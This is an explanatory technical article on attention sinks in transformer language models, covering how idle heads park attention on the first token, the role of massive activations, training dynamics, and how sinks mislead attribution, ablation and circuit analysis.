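# How attention sinks and other no-op mechanisms mislead attribution and circuit discovery

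## Attention, sinks and the tools for interpreting them

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of a language model's attention although it carries little information relevant to the input. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that make up the input. The sink is usually the first token, often a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) marker that is placed before every text and has no meaning of its own. Sinks arise in transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer moves information between tokens through attention heads, components that run in parallel in every layer, and a large model has thousands of them. On any given text, many heads have no useful information to move. These heads put most of their attention on the sink and change the model's state very little. Such a step is called a no-op, a programming term for an instruction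 that does nothing.

Sinks complicate interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by what its parts do. Suppose a head puts 95% of its attention on the first token while the model processes a Wikipedia article. Three researchers could measure this head correctly and still draw different conclusions. One looks at the attention weights and concludes that the first token is very important. Another sets the head's output to zero, finds that the model predicts the article just as well as before, and concludes that the head does not matter. The third replaces the head's output with its output on a page of computer code, sees the predictions shift, and concludes that the head does matter.

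The case is invented, but similar heads exist. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, describe one in Llama 2-7B, an open model from Meta. Head 25 of layer 16 attends mostly to the first token on Wikipedia text, but to other tokens on code from GitHub. Setting the head's contribution to zero barely changed the model's prediction error on Wikipedia but clearly raised it on GitHub. They call the head dormant on Wikipedia text and active on code.

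Removing such heads often has little effect. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, switched off single heads in Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B and tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. Accuracy stayed near the baseline when the head attended heavily to BOS, but sometimes dropped when they switched off one of the others. However, *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports that in models that handle sound and images as well as text, removing heads with similarly high sink attention could raise or lower performance. So one cannot tell from the 95% whether a head matters.

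### How a head computes its output

At every layer a transformer holds one vector for each token position. A head multiplies the vector at position $i$ by three learned matrices and so obtains a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. Queries and keys determine where the attention goes, and the value vector is what the head would copy from that position. For each position $j$ in view, the head takes the dot product of $q_i$ and $k_j$ and divides it by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. A function called softmax then turns these scores into weights $\alpha_{ij}$, and the head adds up the value vectors in those proportions:

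$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

The sums stop at $i$ because in most language models a position has access only to itself and to earlier positions.

Softmax exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so the weights at each position are all positive and add up to one. A head therefore cannot attend to nothing. Giving every token a low score doesn't change this, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. With 100 tokens in view and all scores equal, each token gets 1%, and the head outputs the average of all 100 value vectors, which may be large even when no output is needed. The head can instead concentrate its weight on one harmless token. A score about 7.5 higher than the rest is enough to give one of the 100 tokens 95% of the attention. *Attention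 Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, describes this sum-to-one constraint as a widely discussed explanation of why sinks form.

The weighted sum $o_i$ goes through one more multiplication, by the head's output matrix $W_O$, before it reaches the rest of the model. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed that the heads of a layer amount to independent units, each of which adds its own result to a running vector. They call this running vector the residual stream. Leaving aside some rescaling, a layer's heads change it at position $i$ as follows:

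$$x_i \;\to\; x_i + \sum_{h} W_O^{h}\, o_i^{h}$$

Each layer also has an MLP, which processes each position separately and adds its output to the stream in the same way. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, one score for each possible next token. A head can influence the prediction only through the vectors it adds to the stream.

The head in the opening case adds the vector $0.95\,W_O v_1 + 0.05\,W_O \bar{v}$, where $v_1$ is the first token's value vector and $\bar{v}$ is a weighted average of all the others. The attention weight doesn't determine the size of $v_1$. Sink tokens tend to have unusually small value vectors, so the weight of 0.95 often multiplies a vector close to zero. A head's default output is the vector it writes while attending to the sink, which may be nearly zero or nearly fixed.

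Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in small two-layer models. An induction head compares the current token with earlier ones. If it finds a match, it attends to the token that followed the match and makes the model more likely to predict that token again, which helps the model complete a rare surname it has already seen in the text. If there is no match, the head attends to the first token and does nothing. Elhage and colleagues describe a token used this way as a "default or resting position".

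### How researchers noticed the default

Researchers looking for grammar in attention patterns made the early observations of sinks. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) examined the 144 attention heads of BERT, a Google model in which every token can attend to every other, including later ones. The paper found grammatical patterns, but it also found that in layers 6 to 10 more than half of the attention went to the separator, a marker that BERT's input format puts at the end of each passage. Most of the inputs were 128 tokens long and contained two separators, so an even spread would have given the pair 1/64 of the attention.

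Clark and colleagues suggested that attention to the separator is a kind of no-op for cases where a head's function does not apply. In head 10 of layer 8, for example, direct objects attend to their verbs, and the head picks the right verb 86.8% of the time on a standard set of parsed newspaper text. Words that are not nouns, to which this function does not apply, attend mostly to the separator. Clark and colleagues doubted another possible explanation, that the separator collects a summary of its passage for other heads to use. A token that collects a summary should attend broadly over the passage, but the separators put more than 90% of their attention on themselves and each other.

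To test the idea, Clark and colleagues computed gradients, which give the change in BERT's training loss for a tiny change in each attention weight. From layer 5 on, where the separator starts to draw heavy attention, the gradients for attention to it become very small. The head's output $o_i$ is a weighted sum of value vectors, so the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to $\alpha_{ij}$ is the dot product $v_j \cdot \partial L/\partial o_i$. A gradient near zero therefore means that the separator's value vector adds almost nothing that the loss is sensitive to. This is decent support for the no-op reading, but it covers only small changes in attention and does not show what would happen if the head were removed. Clark and colleagues offered the proposal as speculation.

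In the same year, Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads. On sentences from Wikipedia, 57% of all attention went to the first token, and in some heads the share was more than 97%. They interpreted this as the default when nothing relevant occurs elsewhere in the sentence, named it "null attention", and excluded it from their analysis. Excluding it was sensible for a study of syntax, but it was a large adjustment. The remaining weights no longer added up to one. To measure how widely each head spreads its attention, Vig and Belinkov had to rescale those weights and also leave out every token with more than 90% of its attention on the first.

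The term "attention sink" comes from an engineering problem. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, wanted to run models on endless streams of text, such as a conversation that lasts all day, while storing keys and values for the most recent tokens only. The models collapsed as soon as the first few tokens dropped out of storage. Xiao and colleagues measured the damage in perplexity, a score for prediction error on which a model that guessed evenly among $N$ tokens would get $N$. They tested Llama-2-13B on a 65,000-token book:

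| Tokens in storage | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| The latest 1,024 | 5,158.07 |
| The first 4 and the latest 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks in place of the first 4, and the latest 1,020 | 5.60 |

Replacing the first tokens with line breaks worked nearly as well as keeping the original words, so the model can hardly have depended on the content of those tokens. Xiao and colleagues concluded that the initial positions absorb unneeded attention. They argue that training settles on these positions most easily because all later tokens can attend to them.

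This result is compatible with the finding of Sok and colleagues that removing a head devoted to the BOS token barely affects a model's performance, because the two experiments remove different things. Zeroing one such head removes one default output, while deleting the sink token removes the largest term from the softmax denominator in every head that attended mostly to that token. The attention weights must still add up to one, so all those heads simultaneously start copying from tokens that had previously received almost no attention.

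Attention sinks are stronger in larger models of the same family. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B goes to the BOS token in a typical prompt. They also measured the share of heads with an average attention weight of at least 0.8 on BOS, which was 78% of the 405B model's 16,128 heads, compared with 73% of heads in the 70B version and 46% in the 8B version.

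Some model designers now try to get rid of sinks. Su and colleagues list gates that can shrink a head's output directly, as well as learned sinks, which are extra entries in the softmax that don't correspond to any token. Learned sinks do not always work. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a trial in which the learned sink absorbed much of the attention in some heads while the first token remained the main sink in others. The developers left the learned sink out of the final design. According to *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026), the first token can also draw substantial attention in DeepSeek-V4, despite a built-in sink. Sinks also occur in vision transformers, where uninformative background patches play this role. Su and colleagues define a sink by the mismatch between how much attention a token receives and how little it contributes, so they insist that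 heavy attention alone is not enough to identify one.

### Attribution, ablation, patching and circuits

**Attribution** assigns each part of the input, or each component of the model, a share of the responsibility for an output. The simplest method for transformers is to treat the attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ as the importance of token $j$ for position $i$. Clark and colleagues introduce attention weights this way. Other methods use gradients, as Clark and colleagues did in their test of the separator. Both approaches use quantities from an ordinary run and leave the model's computation unchanged.

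In **ablation**, a researcher replaces a component's output and measures how much worse the model does. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros. Sok and colleagues did this by zeroing a head's output matrix $W_O$, which removes one term from the sum in the residual stream and leaves the layer's other heads unchanged. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider this slightly more principled than zero ablation, because zero has no special meaning for an activation (any value computed inside a network). Resample ablation uses the component's output on some other input.

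**Activation patching** copies an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on a contrasting prompt. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, the researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces one activation with its saved counterpart. If the logit for "Paris" rises relative to the logit for "Rome", the replaced activation carries information about which landmark the prompt names. The researcher repeats this for every component of interest. Both prompts are in English and state the location of a building, so the patch leaves those properties unchanged, whereas an ablation might disturb them too. Large models have too many components to patch one at a time, so researchers often use attribution patching, which estimates all the effects at once from gradients. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What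 Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, call activation patching a central tool of the field.

A **circuit** is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. The best-known example explains how GPT-2 small continues "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". It includes name mover heads, which copy a name to the end of the sentence, and S-inhibition heads, which reduce the name movers' attention to the name that occurs twice. Researchers usually test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and checking whether the behaviour survives. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a paper on a software toolkit for such work, defines faithfulness as the behaviour's survival under this test. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results apply only to the distribution of prompts used to obtain them.

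## How an attention head does nothing

A head does nothing when one token takes nearly all of its attention and that token's value vector is small. Either condition alone is not enough. Take a head at the second position of a text, with only BOS and the word "cat" in view. Let every vector have two dimensions, and let the value vectors already include the multiplication by $W_O$. The value vector of "cat" is (2, −1) and that of BOS is (0.1, 0). If the scores, already divided by $\sqrt{d}$, are 4 for BOS and 1 for "cat", the weight on BOS is

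$$\alpha_{\text{BOS}} = \frac{e^{4}}{e^{4}+e^{1}} \approx 0.953$$

and "cat" gets the remaining 0.047. The head adds 0.953 × (0.1, 0) + 0.047 × (2, −1), or about (0.19, −0.05), to the residual stream. The table compares this with two variants.

| Scores (BOS, "cat") | Weights | Value vector of BOS | Output | Length of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1 | 0.953, 0.047 | (0.1, 0) | (0.19, −0.05) | 0.20 |
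| 4, 7 | 0.047, 0.953 | (0.1, 0) | (1.91, −0.95) | 2.13 |
| 4, 1 | 0.953, 0.047 | (−1, 2) | (−0.86, 1.86) | 2.05 |

When the query matches "cat" better, as in the second row, the same head writes a vector about eleven times as long. The last row has the same attention weights as the first, but BOS has an ordinary value vector, so the head's output is far from zero.

Could a head with a strong sink and a large sink value still write nothing, because the other value vectors cancel it? Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove that it hardly can. Suppose a head puts at least $1-\epsilon$ of its attention on the sink, its output is no longer than $\delta$, and no value vector is longer than $V_{\max}$. Then the sink's value vector $v_s$ satisfies

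$$\|v_s\| \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}$$

With the numbers from the first row, the limit is about 0.32, because the remaining tokens have too little weight to cancel anything bigger. By comparison, the value vector of "cat" has a length of 2.24. Fesser and colleagues also trained a single head to output zero for inputs with a certain feature and to reproduce all other inputs. Their runs ended with a sink whose value vector was close to zero.

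### From a massive activation to a sink

In most large language models, the sink begins with a massive activation, a number in the residual stream that is thousands of times larger than its neighbours. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen et al., 2024) defines an activation as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In Llama-2-7B, such values appear in only two of the 4,096 dimensions (1415 and 2533) and on at most two tokens, the first token of the text and the first full stop or line break. Across 100 texts, the largest activation had a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141, so it hardly depends on the text. The median activation was about 0.2. In GPT-2 and Llama-2-13B, only the first token has massive activations, but in Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B they also occur on punctuation and on words such as "and" and "of".

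The first token stands out because it has no earlier positions to attend to, so its attention output is its own value vector, unmixed. Every later token receives an average of several value vectors, and averaging vectors that point in different directions gives a shorter one. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, work this out for value vectors of length one with an expected cosine similarity of $c$ between any two:

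$$\mathbb{E}\,\|o\|^2 = c + (1-c)\sum_j \alpha_j^2$$

For the first token the sum is 1, so the expected squared length is also 1. For a token that attends evenly to four positions, the sum is 1/4, and with $c = 0.25$ the length is about 0.66. In Llama-3.1-8B without a BOS token, the length of the first attention layer's output does shrink with position, from 0.87 at the first token to 0.59 sixty-four tokens later.

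A vector's length can't be the whole signal, though. In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prevented a token in the middle of a text from attending to earlier tokens, and it became a new sink in Llama-2-7B. They got the same result by exaggerating the token's difference from the average attention output. When they multiplied the whole vector by the same factor instead, no sink formed. Later layers seem to respond to how the vector deviates from the average.

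The MLP in the second layer of Llama-2-7B turns this modest difference into a spike. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that for these tokens its output in a spiking dimension $k$ is roughly

$$\text{MLP}(x)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot x)^2$$

where $s$ is a trigger direction that all the spiking dimensions share and $\lambda_k$ is very large in those dimensions only. Because of the square, a token with ten times as large a component along $s$ gets a hundred times the output. The shared direction also explains why the dimensions spike together and in fixed proportions. Li and colleagues single out one neuron in this MLP, number 7890. It has unusually large input weights, responds almost only to the first token and passes its output to a few dimensions, among them 2533.

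Almost any token can produce massive activations when it comes first in a text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tried each of the 32,000 tokens in Llama-2-7B's vocabulary in that position, and 31,887 of them did. The first token attends only to itself, so the attention layer multiplies it by the same matrix in every text, which turns it towards $s$. Something similar happens to full stops and line breaks, because they attend mostly to themselves in the early layers and so avoid most of the averaging.

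The spike stays in the residual stream because later layers add far smaller amounts in those dimensions. One or a few of the last layers then cancel it by writing nearly the same numbers with the opposite sign. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise traces the onset of massive activations to one layer. But *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) reports that they build up over many layers in Microsoft's Phi-2 and Meta's OPT.

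The next step is normalisation. Before each attention layer, the model rescales the vector at every position to a standard length. Leaving out some learned scaling factors, Llama's version is

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{x}{\|x\|}$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions. Sun, Chen and colleagues list the four largest activations at one layer of Llama-2-7B as 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. The first is 1.69 times the second and the third is 1.68 times the fourth, so these are evidently two pairs, one on each sink token. With $\sqrt{d} = 64$ and the other dimensions left out, normalisation turns the first pair into 55.1 and 32.5 and the second into 55.0 and 32.7. A median activation of 0.2 on the same tokens shrinks to less than 0.02. Two different tokens, one with spikes three times as high as the other, thus enter the next attention layer as almost the same vector.

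The head computes its key and value for the sink from this nearly constant vector, so both are nearly constant too. Whether the head then has a sink depends on its queries. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that in heads with sinks, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to the sink's key than to the keys of other tokens. In other heads, the queries are no closer to the sink's key. The sink's score only has to be high relative to the other scores. In Llama-2-7B, scores between ordinary tokens are mostly negative and the scores for the sink tokens are slightly positive, and this difference is enough for softmax to give the sink tokens most of the attention.

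A constant input also makes a small value vector easy to learn, because the value matrix only has to shrink that one input vector. The resulting value vector is the same on nearly every text, so Sun, Chen and colleagues describe the sink's contribution as an implicit bias, a constant that a layer adds regardless of the input.

### Heads that wake on a trigger

A head that always did nothing would be useless, and training could shrink all its weights. Guo and colleagues wanted to know how one head can switch between being active and doing nothing, so they designed a task small enough to analyse completely, the Bigram-Backcopy task. Each sequence starts with BOS and continues with characters from a set of 64. Normally the next character depends only on the current one, with probabilities taken from a collection of Shakespeare's text. Three characters, "t", "e" and the space, are triggers. After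 a trigger, the next character is a copy of the one just before the trigger, so "h" followed by "e" leads to another "h".

Guo and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer, one attention head and one MLP. On a trigger character, the head attends to the preceding character and copies it. On the other 61 characters, it attends to BOS, which has the smallest value vector in the sequence. They call this the active-dormant mechanism. Ablation confirmed that the head does the copying and the MLP predicts the ordinary characters. With the head's output set to zero, the model predicted ordinary characters as well as before but did worse than random guessing on the copies. With the MLP's output set to zero, the ordinary predictions fell to nearly random, while copying stayed clearly better than chance. In this model, at least, the attention pattern reliably shows whether the head matters.

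The sink kept growing after the model had learned the task. Prediction error was close to its minimum within 1,000 training steps, but the score for BOS continued to rise and its value vector continued to shrink. Guo and colleagues explain this by mutual reinforcement. On an ordinary character, the MLP already gives the right prediction, so anything the head adds is likely to be an error. Let $a$ be the score for BOS, $b$ its value vector, $n$ the number of other characters in view and $u$ the sum of their value vectors. If all the other scores are zero, the head adds

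$$\frac{e^{a}}{e^{a}+n}\,b \;+\; \frac{1}{e^{a}+n}\,u$$

Training can reduce the second term by raising $a$. As $a$ rises, the weight on $b$ approaches one, so $b$ becomes the main source of error, and training removes any part of $b$ that changes the prediction. Once $b$ is harmless, raising $a$ further does not add error.

In a simplified version of the model, Guo and colleagues prove that $a$ grows like half the logarithm of training time. Training a hundred times longer adds about 2.3 to the score, which cuts the attention left for other characters roughly tenfold once the sink dominates. They also prove that $b$ approaches a vector whose entries are all equal, which adds the same amount to every character's logit and so has no effect on the prediction. This vector doesn't have to be zero, though from a random start its length falls to about an eighth of its initial value. Each proof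 holds one quantity fixed while the other changes. When both vary, stable solutions without a strong sink also exist, so the theory alone does not explain why training produced a strong sink.

OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, followed a similar course in training. Guo and colleagues ran versions of it saved during training on a short text about summer and winter. In layer 24, the average attention on the first token and the full stop rose quickly to more than 90%, and the value vectors of these tokens shrank most between steps 10,000 and 100,000. In the finished model, they tried 128 random tokens at the end of the text, and the scores for the sink were nearly the same for all of them, as the theory predicts. The evidence fits the theory, but it comes from one layer and one short text, and it can't show that either change caused the other.

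Their example from a fully trained language model is a head in Llama 2-7B that is inactive on Wikipedia text and active on GitHub code. They call it head 25 of layer 16, counting both from zero, but one sentence has head 26, apparently by mistake. They picked this head because its trigger is easy to describe, although "code" is still a much vaguer trigger than three characters. Many other heads also change with the type of text.

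Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Google's Gemma 7B with a sharper trigger. It attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to BOS. The apostrophe has the largest value vector in their example and BOS the smallest, much as in the Bigram-Backcopy task. The head is in the first layer, so no earlier MLP can have written a massive activation for it, and it must recognise BOS in some other way.

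### Why training produces sinks

Xiao and colleagues regarded the sink as a place to put surplus attention, which explains how it helps a single head on a single text. Barbero and colleagues argue that having so many idle heads helps the whole model by protecting it from over-mixing. Every attention layer replaces part of each token's representation with averages over other tokens, and after many rounds of averaging the representations become hard to tell apart.

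To measure mixing, they ask how much the final vector at position $j$ changes when the input vector at position $i$ changes slightly. Information can travel from $i$ to $j$ along many paths, with one step per layer. They derive an upper limit of the form

$$\left\|\frac{\partial x_j^{(L)}}{\partial x_i^{(0)}}\right\| \;\le\; C^{L} \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j}\; \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \bar{\alpha}^{(\ell)}$$

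where $L$ is the number of layers, $C$ limits how much one layer can magnify a change, and $\bar{\alpha}^{(\ell)}$ is the total attention that the heads of layer $\ell$ give to that step of the path, plus a term for the information that stays in the residual stream. Attention to the sink is not available for the paths between other tokens, so the products shrink. The limit leaves out one route, since it ignores that a changed input also changes the attention weights.

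Barbero and colleagues tested the idea in Gemma 7B by replacing a single word, for instance "greatest" with "best". The change spread much further through the other tokens' representations when they left out BOS. Over-mixing predicts this, but Gemma may depend on BOS for other reasons, and a model without its usual first token could react strongly to any change. Such dependence was strong in a small model they trained with BOS always first. Removing BOS reduced the share of heads with a sink from 91% to almost zero and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. A model trained without BOS at the start used whatever token came first as the sink, and 65% of its heads had one.

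The over-mixing account also predicts that models trained on longer texts need more sinks, but the results conflict. Barbero and colleagues trained models with about 120 million parameters and found almost no sinks when the training texts were 128 tokens long, and many when they were longer. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters and found that the share of heads with a sink barely differed between maximum lengths of 256 and 4,096 tokens (42% and 46%). The share fell to 13% when they trained only on predictions with at least 1,024 tokens of context. They conclude that sinks mainly help the model predict from nearby words, because a head can use the first token to ignore distant tokens.

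Mistral-7B provides some evidence against the view that sinks are necessary. When Peng and colleagues removed its BOS token, the sink nearly disappeared and the model's loss fell slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39. However, their texts had at most 64 tokens, so the test is weak evidence about long texts, where over-mixing should be worst. The off-switch and over-mixing accounts are compatible, but the off-switch account has better support. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that models with gates that can turn down each head depending on the current token formed almost no sinks and predicted text equally well, as one would expect if the sink is mainly a substitute for an off switch.

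### Separating massive activations from sinks

Massive activations and sinks usually occur on the same tokens, and Sun, Chen and colleagues concluded that the first cause the second. Later experiments show that each can occur largely without the other. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a series of Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each and changed one part of the recipe at a time. Several of the changes concerned normalisation:

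| Training set-up | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: normalisation before each attention layer and MLP | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Additional normalisation after each of them | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| As above, but before attention for queries and keys only | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| A squashing function on each number in place of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
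| Standard, trained only on predictions with long context | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Normalising the output of each layer prevents it from writing huge values into the residual stream. The squashing function limits every number separately, so one large value can no longer push all the others towards zero, and a spike no longer becomes a constant vector. Sinks still formed in both cases, and with the squashing function they formed in even more heads than before. In the last row, activations are ten times as large as in the standard model, but there are far fewer sinks.

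Other work supports this. Guo and colleagues found massive activations in versions of the Bigram-Backcopy model with three or more layers when they trained with Adam, the usual optimiser for language models. When they used plain gradient descent, the massive activations disappeared but the sinks remained. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that weakening the training signal through the value vectors also shrank massive activations while sinks persisted. Massive activations are therefore part of how the sink forms in a standard model, but training can produce sinks in other ways.

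GPT-2 creates attention sinks in its own way. It adds a learned vector to each token according to its position, and each head adds a fixed vector, the query bias, to all its queries. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, point out that every attention score therefore includes the dot product of the query bias with the key of the token being attended to. This term does not depend on which token is attending, and it is exceptionally large for the first position. This is because the first layer's MLP turns the first token's position vector into massive activations in dimensions 138, 378 and 447, and the key matrices turn these into keys that point in the same direction as the query bias.

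Ran-Milo and colleagues checked each step by interfering with it in the smallest GPT-2, on 300 passages of film reviews, mathematics and code. Without interference, tokens in the second half of a passage gave the first position 56% of their attention on average in layers 4 to 11. The table shows how much of that remained:

| Interference | Attention to the first position, relative to the original |
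|---|---|
| First token given the second token's position vector | 3.0% |
| MLP-processed position signals of the first two tokens swapped | 6.2% |
| Raw position vectors swapped at the same point | 99.0% |
| Query bias set to zero | 44.7% |
| Key weights for the three massive dimensions set to zero | 65.2% |
| Key weights for three random dimensions set to zero | 100.0% |
| Embedding of the BOS token set to zero | 99.7% |

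This account of GPT-2 is convincing because the controls show that the sink depends on position rather than on the token there, and on the processed signal rather than the raw one. The account is incomplete, since much of the sink remains without the query bias and nobody has yet identified what sustains it. It also does not generalize to other models. Many have no query bias, and other researchers have found sinks in transformers without MLPs and in transformers without position information. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that no single part of the circuit is necessary and that sinks form during training from whatever parts a model has.

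Models with similar designs can respond differently to losing BOS. When Peng and colleagues removed it from Llama-3.1-8B, the share of heads with a sink fell only from 94% to 89%, and it was practically unchanged from the third layer on. The new first token had become a sink within two layers. In Mistral-7B, the same change reduced the share from 87% to 2%. They attribute the difference to Mistral's sliding attention window, which excludes the first token as a text gets longer, so training does little to teach the model to recognise the first position.

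### Why no single detector works

Researchers can look for idle heads by testing for sinks, but each of the obvious tests fails on some model. Looking for attention to BOS works in Mistral-7B, but Qwen and Pythia models do not put a BOS token at the start. Looking for attention to the first position misses the full stop that acts as a second sink in Llama-2-7B. Looking for massive activations works in most standard models, but Owen and colleagues applied the usual criterion to more than a dozen models and found none in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2. In one model that Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained, the largest activation was 92, below the threshold of 100, yet 42% of the heads had a sink. Tests based on particular weights, such as dimension 447 in GPT-2 or neuron 7890 in Llama-2-7B, each apply to only one model.

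Attention weights are enough to identify sinks in any of these designs if the search covers every position. Checking whether the head is idle also requires measuring value vectors or, better, the head's output on the text in question. Fesser and colleagues did this for DINOv2-G, a large vision transformer from Meta, and found two groups of sinks. In the early and middle layers, most had value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length. In the deeper layers, many had value vectors of normal length, and the heads that attended to them added almost the same substantial vector to every part of the image.

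## Whether the default state is really inert

An idle head may add nothing to the residual stream, it may add the same vector on every text, or its sink may take part in the computation. Each case needs a different correction. If the head is inert and adds nothing, a researcher can disregard the attention the sink receives and imitate an idle head by zeroing the head's output. If the head adds a constant vector, zero is the wrong baseline, because later layers received that vector throughout training. If the sink takes part in the computation, an analysis that leaves it out misses part of the mechanism.

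A sink can influence a head's output through its value vector $v_s$ or its attention weight $\alpha_{is}$, and an experiment can change either one alone. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes both kinds of test. The first replaces the sink's value vector with zeros, the average value vector over all tokens, or a blend of that average and the original. The second adds $\log \eta$ to the sink's score, with $\eta$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies the sink's weight by $\eta$ before softmax normalizes the weights to sum to one.

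The two tests affect an idle head differently. Zeroing the sink's value vector changes almost nothing if that vector is already close to zero. Removing the sink from the softmax makes the head copy from other tokens, which does harm regardless of what the sink's value vector contains. The collapse that Xiao and colleagues saw when the first tokens dropped out of the cache therefore shows that models need the sink, but not that the sink contributes anything of its own.

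Fesser and colleagues ran both kinds of test on a single-head model they had trained to reproduce some inputs and output zero for others. The model adds the head's output to the input, so the head must write nothing when the input should stay the same. On those inputs, the head put 99.29% of its attention on the sink. Zeroing the sink's value vector left the error at about 0.019, but replacing it with an ordinary token's value vector raised the error to 0.50. Redirecting the attention to other tokens also disrupted the output. The head is inert in the strict sense on these inputs, though its task required it to be.

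### The sink as a constant

If every text starts with a BOS token, no experiment is needed to show that the token's key and value vectors are the same across texts. BOS attends only to itself, so its residual stream at each layer doesn't depend on the rest of the text, and neither do the keys and values computed from it. Other sinks could vary between texts, either because the sink is an ordinary word that starts the text or because it is a full stop that can attend to the words before it.

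Sun, Chen and colleagues tested the variable kind by running Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B without BOS. They changed the massive activations once, in the layer where these first appear, and let the rest of the model run normally. In the 7B model this means at most four numbers. They set them either to zero or to their averages over 100 texts, and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests:

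| Massive activations | 7B: perplexity | 7B: accuracy | 13B: perplexity | 13B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their averages | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing the same number of activations of median size did no harm. The last row is good evidence that the model doesn't need the exact height of a spike. The collapse in the middle row is harder to interpret, because the spike shapes the sink's key as well as its value vector. Without the spike, normalisation turns the sink back into a fairly ordinary token, and the heads that relied on it start copying from the text. This could raise perplexity sharply even if the sink's value vector were zero. So the experiment is evidence against the idea that the spike carries information, but it doesn't show whether the sink contributes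 a useful constant or nothing.

To see what the sinks actually add, Sun, Chen and colleagues split the attention output into the part that comes from the sinks and the part that comes from all other tokens. In the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", the sinks in Llama-2-7B are "Summer" and the first full stop. Their combined contribution was nearly the same vector at every position, and it looked very similar on other texts. This is the implicit attention bias:

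$$\sum_{s \in \text{sinks}} \alpha_{is}\,v_s \;\approx\; b$$

The vector $b$ is constant only while the sink weights are. When a head becomes active, its attention moves away from the sink, so it starts writing new content and stops writing most of $b$. Comparing the head's active output with zero misses the reduction in $b$.

Owen and colleagues repeated the intervention on a much wider range of models, this time with BOS at the start. Setting massive activations to their averages was harmless in nearly all of them. For BOS itself that had to be so, since its activations are the same on every text and already equal their average. The result is informative only for sinks later in the text, which Owen and colleagues averaged separately. Zeroing gave much more varied results on Wikipedia text:

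| Model | Perplexity, unchanged | Perplexity, massive activations set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 102 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 |

They found no property that reliably separates the fragile models from the robust ones, though models whose activations jump up early and stay level are slightly more likely to be fragile. In models such as OPT, massive activations build up over many layers, so zeroing them where they first appear may remove only the early part, which later layers then replace. If so, a harmless result would mean that the sink survived the intervention, not that the model can do without it.

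If models develop massive activations because they lack a bias term, adding one should make those activations unnecessary. Sun, Chen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 in which each head has an extra learned key vector $k'$ and value vector $v'$ that belong to no token. It performed as well as the standard model and had no massive activations. A version with a dedicated sink token at the start of the text still had them.

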